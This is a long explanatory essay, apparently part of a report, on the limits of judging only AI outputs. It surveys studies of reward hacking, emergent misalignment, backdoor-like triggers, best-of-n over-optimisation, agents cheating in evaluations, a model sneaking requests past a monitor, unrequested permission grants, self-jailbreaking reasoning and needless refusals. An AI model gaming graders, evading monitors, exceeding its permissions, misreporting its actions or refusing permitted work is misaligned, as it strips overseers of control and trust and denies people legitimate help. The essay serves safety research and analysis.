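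In another of the lectures, covered in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), Christiano said that AI systems can notice when they are being tested and adjust to what they think the evaluator is looking for. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he expects better judges to help for the next few generations of models, but thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligence under control.

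### A head start for honesty

People who are less worried reply that honest reasoning has an advantage before any reward is given. One version of this argument, which Cotra also faced, is that training may settle on honesty because it is the simpler policy. Byrnes responds that if MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, can learn that touching a ghost in Pac-Man is bad except when the ghost turns blue, a more capable system can learn that breaking a rule is bad except when it won't get caught. He thinks simplicity could decide between two policies that earn the same reward, but he expects sneaky rule-breaking to earn more than honesty.

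Honest reasoning may also simply be far more common at the start. The KL formula shows how much this is worth. To raise a strategy from p₀ to half of all attempts, the reward gap must be

β × ln( (1 − p₀)/p₀ )

which is 4.6β for a strategy that starts at 1% and 20.7β for one that starts at one in a billion. The second strategy is ten million times rarer, but needs a gap only four and a half times as large. At β = 0.1 that gap is about 2, which is impossible if rewards run from 0 to 1. At β = 0.01 it is only 0.21. A head start is thus strong protection under a heavy KL penalty and rather weak protection under a light one, though a strategy that rare may still never turn up for training to reinforce.

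Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested the effect of deliberately giving a model a head start. They taught gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, a constitution with rules such as avoiding harm, being honest and never gaming an evaluation. They trained it first on invented documents about the rules, then on example answers that followed them, and finally with reinforcement learning, in which a judge checked its answers against the constitution.

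The researchers then trained the model in the opposite direction. They rewrote harmful requests as maths problems and rewarded the model for answering them, while still penalising it for answering the same requests in plain form. Without the constitution, the model gave seriously harmful answers to 82% of new requests of this kind after 60 training steps, up from 8%. The models with the constitution reached 60% in that time, but had more or less caught up after 120 steps. The rate still reached 65% when the researchers kept rewarding the constitution on some of the other prompts. A model whose constitution had no rule against harm learned about as slowly, so the delay wasn't due to that rule in particular.

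The judge scored only the responses, but the reasoning changed too. In 92% of the harmful answers from models with the constitution, the reasoning included an argument that the rules didn't apply, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The figure was 34% for the model without the constitution, which often seemed to treat the request as an ordinary maths problem.

The likely reason is that the update rule reinforces the reasoning along with a high-scoring answer. A model that has learned not to help with weapons will seldom do so unless its reasoning first finds an excuse, so rewarding an answer that helps also reinforces the excuse. Baum argues from incentives alone to a similar conclusion, that training can encourage motivated reasoning, in which the model argues for a conclusion it already leans towards, even if nobody rates the reasoning.

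Khursheed and his co-authors also rewarded cheating on coding tasks, and again the constitution didn't prevent it. But some of the earlier training survived, because the models with the constitution still cheated less than the model without it on a set of written tasks unlike those in the training. The main experiment openly rewarded harmful answers, so it tested how well good character holds up against a large and steady reward gap. A judge that errs only occasionally would probably weaken it more slowly.

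### Whether models aim at the reward

In another reply, the researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that reward need not become a model's goal, because reward strengthens whatever computation came before it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) also write in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that a model can keep doing things that earn high reward without any internal concept of reward. For example, a model that earned its rewards by being helpful might end up helpful without seeking reward.

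Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, which people often confuse. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designers didn't intend, while reward-seeking means working out what would earn a high reward and acting on it. A well-known program that learned to play a boat-racing game hacked its reward by going round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race, but it had no concept of reward.

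The opposite case matters more when only outputs are judged. A model considers writing code that merely recognises the tests, decides against it because a grader would probably catch this, and solves the problem properly. Its answer is exactly what an honest model would give. Both get the same reward, so training doesn't make either kind of reasoning more common relative to the other.

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research found a way to tell such models apart. They trained two copies of the same model on opposite sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty, and the other set swapped these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A model that follows its developers' wishes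 should break the promise less often when its documents say the leadership prefers honesty.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved during its capability training, without safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. In similar tests of coding style, such as the choice between single and double quotation marks, the grader's influence also grew over training, though the strength of the trend varied.

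This doesn't refute Turner, who argued only that reward need not become the goal. But it is a reason not to rely on his point for models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning. The tests can't show whether the late version valued the grader's approval for itself or as a means to something else. They also don't show how the released o3 would behave, since that model had safety training as well.

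### Reasoning that nobody inspected before either

*o1 is a bad idea* (Demski, 2024) argued against reasoning models soon after OpenAI released its first one, o1. When someone asked GPT-4 to think step by step, the steps helped more or less because of what they meant. Nobody had trained the model to write steps that produced better answers. The training behind o1 rewarded any pattern in the steps that led to better answers. That pattern could be better reasoning, but it could also be phrases that steer the model in ways a reader wouldn't notice, or in principle even a private language.

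A fair reply is that nobody could inspect a single forward pass either. People who rated InstructGPT's answers didn't know what computation had produced them, so the reward couldn't reflect whether that computation was good or bad. Demski concedes in a footnote that a lot goes on inside the network that we don't understand, but argues that the computation there is relatively weak and that nobody had trained GPT-4 to prompt itself cleverly.

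A commenter went further and suggested that models that reason aloud might be safer than models that don't, if their written reasoning stays faithful after reinforcement learning. That condition may not hold, since Yan and Hewitt found that a misspecified reward on the output can leave the reasoning looking innocent. Still, a reward on the answer never measured how a model reached it. Reasoning models do much more that goes unmeasured, but at least some of it is text that a person could read.

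### From cheating on tests to other misconduct

A judge that rewards cheating on one kind of task may also change how a model behaves elsewhere. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks that had loopholes, and gave them hints about how to cheat. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) summarises the results: models that learned to cheat went on to pretend to share their developers' aims, sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals, although the training tasks involved only code. Researchers call this spread emergent misalignment.

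Jose and Stastny, of Redwood Research, reproduced the effect with Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta. They altered the tests for 103 programming problems so that correct code would fail. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran, or by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected outputs. The researchers repeated the training five times, and trained other copies of the model on a version of the tasks with the loopholes closed.

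They then looked for misconduct unrelated to coding tests. In one scenario the model could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system, and in another it could frame a colleague to gain influence. An automated auditor also tested the model in 101 further scenarios. Misconduct rose as the models learned to cheat, but not in models that never learned to.

In both Anthropic's experiment and this one, the most reliable way to prevent the spread was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. This is called inoculation prompting, and one of the prompts gave passing the tests as the only goal. The models still learned to cheat, but on the other scenarios they scored much like models that had never learned to. Models trained with and without permission to cheat earned their rewards by cheating on the same problems and differed only in what their instructions allowed, so rewarding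 an answer evidently doesn't determine by itself what a model learns from giving it.

Another replication in 2026, by Golechha and colleagues, however, found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting in the models they tested. Jose and Stastny tried to prepare a model in advance by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a helpful way to find flaws in tests. The model came to speak well of cheating, even when challenged. Yet after it learned to cheat, its combined misconduct scores were higher (0.37 to 0.55) than those of models that had learned to cheat without the documents or an inoculation prompt (0.25 to 0.36).

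Later training can hide the problem without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of ordinary helpful conversations and code with undisclosed security flaws. Even when flawed code made up 90% of the mixture, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to standard test questions were misaligned. But when the researchers asked for answers formatted as Python code, a model trained on 20% flawed code gave misaligned answers 22% of the time. Training on 10,000 good conversations after the flawed code left the same kind of trigger in place. Similarly, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a model that had learned to cheat still misbehaved in some contexts after preference training.

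Inoculation prompts can leave triggers too. In some of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, a harmless instruction worded like the inoculation prompt brought the misconduct back, even when the instruction meant the opposite. They trained the models to imitate examples and did not use reinforcement learning. The effect was smaller but still present when the examples came from the model itself or included written reasoning. Those conditions are closer to how Anthropic has used inoculation prompting to train its own models.

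## What happens when a model searches and acts before it answers?

The oldest argument for judging only outputs treats deliberation as a search for the output the judge would rate highest, so it depends on the judge giving harmful outputs low ratings. But judges make mistakes, and a model that considers more possible outputs is more likely to find one the judge overrates. A model with tools can also do harm before there is any answer to rate.

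### Choosing the best of many answers

The simplest search against a judge is best-of-n. The model independently writes n answers to the same request, a reward model scores them, and the software returns the highest-scoring answer.

Suppose that 1% of the model's answers are bad but score higher than any good answer. Best-of-n then returns a bad answer whenever at least one of the n candidates is bad, which has a probability of

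1 − 0.99ⁿ

| Candidates (n) | Chance of returning a bad answer | Distance from the original model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0 |
| 10 | 10% | 1.4 |
| 100 | 63% | 3.6 |
| 500 | 99% | 5.2 |

The distance in the last column is the KL divergence, the same quantity that a KL penalty charges for. To calculate it, give each answer a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the model's answers that score lower. For a single answer, every rank is equally likely. For the best of n, the probability density of the rank is n uⁿ⁻¹, which piles up near 1. The divergence between the two is

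∫₀¹ n uⁿ⁻¹ ln(n uⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n − (n−1)/n

The calculation assumes that no two answers tie. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the formula is still an upper limit when answers do tie. The true distance can be smaller, for example if the model often gives the same answer twice.

The distance grows very slowly. A model that gave only the bad answers would be just ln 100, or about 4.6, away from the original. A limit on distance that allows choosing among 500 candidates therefore also allows a model that gives only bad answers.

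Best-of-n can't make any answer more than n times as likely as before, which gives some protection against rarer mistakes. If the original model gives an answer once in a billion attempts, best-of-n with n at 500 returns it less than once in two million. The danger comes from flaws in the judge that the original model's answers already trigger fairly often.

This is a problem for the argument, because the judge's rare mistakes matter more as a model gets better at finding highly rated outputs. A judge that is right about 99% of ordinary answers may be wrong about nearly all the answers that a long search returns.

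### Higher scores, worse answers

Real judges are usually wrong by varying amounts. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) consider a judge whose score is an answer's true quality plus a random error. If quality and error are both normally distributed and vary equally, half of any gain in the score is real. For example, if each has a standard deviation of one point, the highest-scoring of 100 answers will score about 3.5 points above average but be only about 1.8 points better.

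*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

Gao and his co-authors, all at OpenAI, found that real reward models do worse than this. Human ratings were too expensive for the experiment, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of people. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its comparisons, then searched for the answers that the smaller models rated highest. As the search went on, the large model's scores rose at first and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL distance, the results for best-of-n fitted the formula

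R(d) = d(α − βd)

where R is the improvement in the large model's score, and α and β depend on the smaller reward model. The improvement peaks at d = α/2β and is gone at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula after trying up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Reinforcement learning produced the same rise and fall, but moved the model much further from the original for the same gain. A KL penalty didn't help much in these experiments. At any distance from the original model, the large model's score was the same with the penalty as without it, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

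More recent studies look at models that search when they answer. Khalaf and colleagues proved that with best-of-n and some similar methods, the true quality of the answers changes direction at most once as the search gets longer. It only rises if the judge is good enough, but with a bad judge it may fall from the start, or rise up to a threshold and then decline. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, also proved that the quality of best-of-n's answers can decline once n passes a critical value, and designed an alternative that avoids this.

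Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured the decline on problems with known answers. They generated up to 512 answers to each problem with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, and used a reward model to choose one. On school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 answers. On harder reasoning problems, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

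Their remedy, called caution, subtracts points from answers that look unlike the model's typical ones, because the reward model is least reliable on those. With 512 candidates, this raised accuracy to 81.1% on the mathematics and 11.0% on the harder problems. But on the harder problems the reward model did more harm than good, since ignoring it and choosing the most typical answer reached 22.1%.

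Caution can rule out an exceptionally good answer, because such an answer is also untypical. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proposes another variant of best-of-n that provably removes reward hacking, but acknowledges that it may be too conservative in practice. Khalaf's group instead looks for the best place to stop. This requires some reliable ratings for calibration, which may be hard to get for the tasks where mistakes matter most.

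Developers can also collect more preference data, but this helps slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which the distance an AI model can safely move grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as much data adds only about 2.3 to that distance. For best-of-n, this allows roughly ten times as many candidates, but the best achievable quality rises only with the square root of that logarithm.

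They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. They trained smaller judges on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tried up to 8,192 candidates. The square root of the logarithm fitted the results closely, and far better than growth in proportion to the data. Aouad and colleagues expect long-running agents to make over-optimisation worse.

All these experiments used fairly small judges, and most used another model in place of people, so their numbers won't carry over directly to the systems that companies sell. But the winner's curse applies to any imperfect judge, and whether quality falls depends on how wrong the judge is about the answers it scores highest.

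### Is reasoning a search?

Developers can build a search around a model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes best-of-n, majority voting and tree search, in which software extends promising lines of reasoning and drops the others. Majority voting returns the most common answer without using a judge, so it can't exploit a judge's errors, but the most common answer can still be wrong.

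A reasoning model may do something similar within a single chain of thought, drafting a solution, checking it, abandoning it and trying another. *ELAIPBench* (2025), which tested how well models understand AI research papers, found that about half of the reasoning text was this kind of self-checking, often beginning with "Wait" or "Alternatively". The judge sees only the solution the model settles on.

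One important difference from best-of-n is that the drafts aren't independent, because the model has read the earlier ones before writing the next. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes longer reasoning as repeatedly reconsidering earlier solutions, and reports a hypothesis that solutions run long when the model starts with a flawed idea and struggles to recover from it. If ten drafts share the same mistake, they are little more useful than one. The formula 1 − 0.99ⁿ then overstates how quickly the model will come across a flaw in the judge.

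The other difference is that the model, rather than the judge, chooses among the drafts, using whatever standard it learned in training. If it learned to recognise correct answers, more drafts should make the result better. But if it learned what the judge tends to overlook, it can aim for that directly instead of relying on a lucky draft, so the formula understates the danger.

Coding agents come closest to a real best-of-n search, because they can often run the tests while they work. If the same tests decide the reward, an agent that keeps editing a program until it passes is using the judge to guide its search. Honest programmers work this way too, but the method goes wrong when passing the tests is easier than solving the problem.

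### Doing harm before the answer

The claim that harm must pass through an output is true of an agent only if we count every command it gives as an output. A judge who reads only the final message, or the final version of some files, sees only part of what the agent did.

Two agents could fix the same bug and hand over identical code, even if one of them ran short of disk space along the way and deleted a colleague's files. Both would get the same reward, because the deletion is part of the deliberation c, and the reward r(q, o) does not depend on c.

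Even if a judge learns of the deletion and gives it a low rating, that may make such deletions rarer in future but doesn't bring the files back. When a chatbot suggests a harmful command, somebody still has to carry it out, whereas an agent's own command takes effect at once. A single command can therefore be enough to take an agent outside what Christiano calls low-stakes situations, in which developers can correct bad behaviour before it does serious damage.

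Tools do even more damage to the argument that a short answer leaves nothing to plot for. In the example of the company adviser, recommending the plan that would bring the model more computing power cost it δ in reward. An adviser with access to the company's accounts has another option. It can recommend the best plan, o₁, and buy the computing power itself while preparing its advice. The judge sees the best plan and gives it full marks:

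r(q, o₁) − r(q, o₁) = 0

The penalty for plotting has fallen from δ to zero. Training on the answer no longer discourages the purchase, though it doesn't encourage it either unless the extra power helps with tasks that the judge rates.

The same argument holds only if no step before the answer has effects that outlast the task and influence later rewards. Agents leave such effects behind in ordinary work, such as saved files, scheduled jobs and changed permissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, describes a simulation in which a user asked GPT-6 Astra to set up an hourly helper to deal with failing code checks. Without asking the user, the model gave the helper much broader permissions than it needed and switched off the requirement to approve each action. OpenAI says that misconduct of this sort generally comes from eagerness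 to finish and a loose reading of instructions. It saw no sign of a wider plan in these simulations, but the permissions would still have outlasted the task.

Agents' tasks are also longer. If one reward at the end covers hundreds of actions, training favours early actions that help later in the same task. That teaches the model to plan, which customers want, but a model that can plan across a day's work is no longer short-sighted in the way the argument requires.

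### How often agents cheat

Two organisations have counted how often agents cheat by examining the agents' actions as well as their final outputs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's o3 on two sets of tasks. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) reports that o3 hacked the reward in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a varied set of mostly software tasks. The rate was more than 43 times as high on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and on one of those tasks o3 eventually hacked the reward in every run.

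A possible reason is that o3 could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench. METR suggests that this made the function easier to bypass and may have prompted the model to consider doing so. If so, it supports the worry about agents that can search for ways to exploit whatever scores them. But the RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and the software around the model was different.

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, an analysis of its tests of hacking skill. In each test, a model is supposed to find a secret string of characters by hacking a simulated computer system within set limits. The analysis defines cheating as going outside those limits, or breaking an explicit rule, to reach the goal by a shortcut. Nobody prompted the models to cheat.

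A language model served as the monitor and read the complete log of each run, including the tested model's reasoning and actions. The researchers revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against cases of cheating that people had found. It probably missed some cases, so they treat their rates of cheating as lower bounds.

Every model tried to cheat in some runs, commonly by searching the internet for solutions or attacking systems that weren't the target. On one task that a configuration error had made impossible, a model used an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems. It did no damage. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less than others, which suggests to AISI that the details of training matter a great deal.

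When asked afterwards, the models didn't always admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. A judge who relied on their own accounts would therefore have missed much of the cheating.

The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates for several of the models, over 475 runs each. They range from 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The small differences among the three OpenAI models could be due to chance.

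| Evaluator | Tasks | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| METR, 2025 | HCAST | o3 0.7% |
| METR, 2025 | RE-Bench | o3 about 30% |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking tests | GPT-5.4 14.1%, GPT-5.6 Sol 12.6%, GPT-5.5 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 9.1% |

We can't compare METR's rates with AISI's because the tasks, definitions and detection methods differ. But METR's two rates for o3 show that the same model can cheat rarely on one set of tasks and often on another, so a low rate on one test is weak evidence about other tasks. Neither study shows how the developers judged the models in training, so we can't tell how much of the cheating came from judging only outputs.

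Even the lowest rate would matter at scale. If an agent cheated in 0.7% of a million similar tasks, that would be 7,000 cases.

### Judging every action

One reply is to treat every action as an output and have the judge read the whole log. If a stands for the agent's tool calls and their results, the reward changes from r(q, o) to r(q, a, o), and the agent that deleted its colleague's files can now score lower than the one that didn't. Buying computing power once again lowers the adviser's reward, provided the judge notices the purchase and objects to it. The judge still doesn't need to see the written reasoning.

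Developers already do some of this. OpenAI says its training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions. Some of its safety tests for agents rate the actions as well as the final reply.

OpenAI tested whether this training carries over to new situations by giving its models extremely difficult hacking problems and planting an easier but unauthorised target nearby. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did. OpenAI had not built training tasks of this kind, so the result is some evidence that penalties for bad actions can teach a model to avoid more than the particular actions a judge caught. The test covers only two planted targets, though, and OpenAI cautions that it doesn't show the model would respect every limit elsewhere.

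The judge also has to be able to recognize misconduct from the log. OpenAI's tests suggest that the actions alone are enough to reveal many severe kinds, such as highly destructive commands. Subtler kinds are harder to detect. If a model deliberately does poor work on a safety experiment, its log may look the same as that of a model that did its best and failed.

The judge also won't always recognise that an action is harmful. In another of OpenAI's tests, researchers told GPT-6 Astra to carry out a coding task while secretly sabotaging something. A monitor built for the test read the whole log and caught nearly all the successful sabotage. But in one case the model sent requests to a system that nobody was monitoring and presented this as a small, permitted test alongside its real work. The monitor didn't rate this as suspicious enough to flag.

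Long logs are harder to check. *Reasoning Strategies in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models used to check reasoning worked well only on short or simple chains and became less accurate as the chains grew longer and more complex. The same probably applies to logs with hundreds of actions, although newer judges may be more accurate.

The other common reply is to let the judge deliberate too. Christiano's original proposal already assumed this, since Arthur predicted the rating Hugh would give an action after considering it at length. A judge with tools can run the code, look up the sources and try inputs that the fixed tests left out. In the matrix example, the judge could try an input with a space after a comma and find the defect in the script.

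Suppose that deliberation makes the judge a hundred times more reliable, so that only 0.01% of the model's answers are bad and look best. By the best-of-n formula, the chance of returning a bad answer from 500 candidates then drops from 99% to 5%, but with 10,000 candidates it is back up to 63%. A hundredfold improvement in the judge makes up for a hundredfold increase in the search, so it matters which of the two improves faster. The judge has the advantage of only having to check the answer that the model chose. But extra thought can't make up for missing information, so a judge who sees only the final answer still doesn't know about the deleted files.

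Neither reply solves the problem of timing. A judge who reads the log afterwards can improve the next version of the model, but can't undo what the agent has already done. Some systems therefore check commands before running them. In OpenAI's coding product Codex, a feature called Auto-review has a second model examine certain risky commands and block those it classifies as unsafe.

### From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra

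The best evidence that developers can reduce harmful actions comes from OpenAI's own comparisons of these two models. Its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports results from an internal test of computer use, with tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour. The rate of unwanted outcomes was 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.4% for GPT-6 Astra. With Auto-review, which checks each risky command before it runs, the rates were 4.3% and 1.8%. Auto-review therefore prevented most of the older model's unwanted outcomes, and better training alone reduced the rate by slightly more than that.

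The system card describes a similar test in simulated workplaces, with email, web browsing and sales software. The instructions were ambiguous and the permissions complicated, but every task had a safe solution. Bad outcomes fell from 18.8% to 3.4%. Unauthorised transactions, the most common kind, fell from 38.0% to 6.8%. When the models also received a written policy on when to ask the user for confirmation, bad outcomes overall fell from 8.0% to 3.0%.

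These tasks were designed to provoke misconduct, so we can't infer much about everyday use from the rates. To study everyday use, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff's past work and had both models redo the last step of each, while another model simulated the tools' responses. A monitor flagged serious misconduct 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol and 34 times for GPT-6 Astra, or in 0.135% and 0.063% of tasks. By this measure, misconduct fell by about half, a much smaller improvement than in the tests designed to provoke it. One kind of misconduct became more common, as GPT-6 Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often.

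GPT-6 Astra also mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did (in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8%). When OpenAI excluded these cases, GPT-6 Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags, so the awareness stated in its reasoning doesn't explain the improvement. Unstated awareness might explain part of it, and OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra can do more without writing its reasoning down.

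*GPT-6 Astra: the system card, alignment and what comes next*, a LessWrong post, quotes an exchange in which a critic objected that low rates of cheating are not the same as alignment. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon agreed, and expected the metrics to stop working abruptly at some point, but still thought GPT-6 Astra was in a real sense more aligned than its predecessor.

A test that AISI ran for the system card supports both of them. AISI put GPT-6 Astra in simulated hacking exercises where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, the model took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When they more explicitly ruled out using it, the model did so in 2 of 500. The model often suspected that the targets weren't real, so it might behave better with real ones. But it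 evidently stays within a limit much more reliably when the instructions state it.

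## Does thinking longer make a model's behaviour safer?

In 2024, OpenAI introduced a method that teaches a model the text of its safety rules and trains it to reason about them before it answers. If that works, long deliberation could make answers safer even though the judge sees only the final answer. But other researchers have found models whose reasoning leads them to answer requests they would otherwise refuse.

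### Teaching a model the rules

Preference training shows a model which answers rate well and leaves it to work out the rules behind the ratings. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) argues that this is one reason why models help with some malicious requests and refuse some harmless ones. Another is that ordinary chatbots have to answer at once. The proposed method has five steps:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
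2. The model receives requests that raise safety questions, along with the relevant part of OpenAI's safety policy. It writes reasoning that refers to the policy, then an answer.
3. A judge model that also has the policy filters out poor examples, and OpenAI deletes the policy text from the prompts of the rest.
4. OpenAI fine-tunes the model to imitate both the reasoning and the answers. The prompts no longer contain the policy, so the model has to learn what it says.
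5. In reinforcement learning, the model answers more requests and the judge rewards answers that comply with the policy.

Step 4 trains the reasoning directly. In step 5, the judge scores the responses, as BlueDot's *deliberative alignment* explains. Leaving the reasoning out of the reward avoids teaching the model to write reasoning that merely looks good. OpenAI calls deliberative alignment a combination of process and outcome supervision, so it doesn't rely on judging outputs alone. The full paper reports that, in experiments with parts of the method, supervising the process gave the model a strong initial tendency to reason about safety, which reinforcement learning then refined.

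In OpenAI's example, a user sends a message in a simple letter-substitution code and tells the model not to print the decoded text. The model decodes the message in its reasoning and finds a request for a payment method the police can't trace. It then recalls the policy on helping people break the law, notes that the code is probably a trick, and refuses.

The safety report for o1, by OpenAI (2024), compares the model with GPT-4o, which answers without written reasoning:

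| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult harmful requests handled safely | 71.3% | 92% |
| Toxic conversations with real users handled safely | 94.5% | 98% |
| Harmless requests that sound dangerous, answered | 92.4% | 94% |
| Harmful requests with images handled safely | 99% | 96% |
| Harmless requests with images answered | 48% | 96% |

On text, o1 was better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program), which is a better result than simply refusing more often. With images, it was far more willing to answer harmless requests but slightly less safe on harmful ones.

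The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, called the results better than he would have expected and noted that o1 did somewhat better with more time to think. He also pointed out that most of the test's jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round safety training) were designed for models that don't reason about a policy.

### Reasoning past a refusal

Yong and Bach (2026), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, studied open-weight reasoning models that developers had made by training ordinary chat models on mathematics, science or code. The original models helped with fewer than 5% of 313 clearly harmful requests. The reasoning models, given 500 tokens to think, helped with 60% to 95%. The threshold for a harmful answer was low for both groups, at 2 on a scale from 1 to 5.

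Nobody had tried to trick these models. When asked for a strategy for stealing customers' credit card details from a shop, one model wrote that this was a serious crime, then wondered whether the user might be a security professional testing defences. It then suggested recruiting an employee who could install card skimmers. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking, because the model supplies an excuse that a user would normally have to invent. It occurred in 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model.

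The models could still recognise harmful requests. Their reasoning identified the request as harmful in more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, and when asked directly, the models classified 95% to 99% of the requests as unsafe. One of the model families, s1.1, was trained on only 1,000 examples, and the researchers found none of the common justifications for complying in them.

To test whether the excuses made a difference, Yong and Bach located two directions in the activations of s1.1-7B, one tracking compliance and the other the perceived harmfulness of the request. A self-jailbreaking sentence raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered the harmfulness score by 2.9. When they made the model rewrite that sentence without an excuse, the scores changed by only −0.2 and 0.1, respectively. When they raised the harmfulness signal after an excuse, the model refused more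 often.

This is a problem for anyone who relies on rewarding correct answers. Some of the models had learned to reason purely through reinforcement learning, on tasks unrelated to safety. Their refusals broke down even though nobody had rewarded a harmful answer.

Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, cite several earlier studies that generally found open reasoning models to be significantly less safe than the models they were built from. In their own data, up to 75% of the examples were unsafe. They note that companies with closed models usually add another round of safety training before release, while many open developers skip this costly step. This difference probably explains much of the contrast with o1.

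### What safety data restores

Surprisingly little training data can repair the damage. Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B with 50 examples of safety reasoning mixed into its 1,000 science examples. The new model refused more than 95% of harmful requests and did as well as before on mathematics and science. In about 37% of its safe runs, the model still made an excuse in its reasoning before refusing, which a judge who saw only the answers would have missed.

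A high refusal rate can also come from excessive caution. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested safety training on four open-weight reasoning models, using 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,885 harmless ones. Training Qwen3-8B on the 1,000-example collection from which Yong and Bach drew their 50 examples cut its harmful answers from 86.9% to 41.0%, but raised its needless refusals from 6.0% to 45.5%. Training gpt-oss-20b on the same data had the opposite effect, cutting needless refusals from 44.9% to 14.8% but raising harmful answers from 26.5% to 71.7%.

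Results also depend heavily on the test. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports that having a model write its own safety examples reduced Qwen3-8B's average failure rate from 19.57% to 4.50%. When Ri and her colleagues tried ThinkSafe on the same model, harmful answers fell from 86.9% to 30.9%, but needless refusals rose from 6.0% to 44.6%. They had chosen harder harmful prompts because models already do nearly perfectly on the standard ones. The average in *ThinkSafe* also combines three tests of harmful answers with one of harmless requests, so needless refusals get only a quarter of the weight.

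### More time or different training

Comparing o1 with GPT-4o, or a reasoning model with the chat model it came from, changes two things at once. The models have had different training, and only one of them thinks before answering. Let H be the share of harmful requests that a model helps with. The total change is then

H(new, thinking) − H(old) = [H(new, no thinking) − H(old)] + [H(new, thinking) − H(new, no thinking)]

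The first bracket is the effect of training, and the second is the effect of thinking. Yong and Bach's main figures give only the sum of the two. To measure the effect of thinking, researchers have to compare the same model with its thinking turned on and off.

| Source | Model | Effect of turning thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Ri and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning | Complies more, with harmful and harmless requests alike |
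| Ri and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b | Refuses more, harmful and harmless requests alike |
| *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* | Qwen3-32B | Jailbreaks succeed 3.1 times as often on one set of requests |
| *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* | gpt-oss-20b and 120b | Stronger jailbreaks succeed less often |
| *SafeRBench* | Qwen3, smallest and largest | Riskier answers |
| *SafeRBench* | Qwen3, mid-sized | Safer answers |

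*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) and *SafeRBench* (2025) report both harm and benefit from thinking. The results for Qwen3 don't fully agree, which suggests that the effect depends on the test requests as well as the model.

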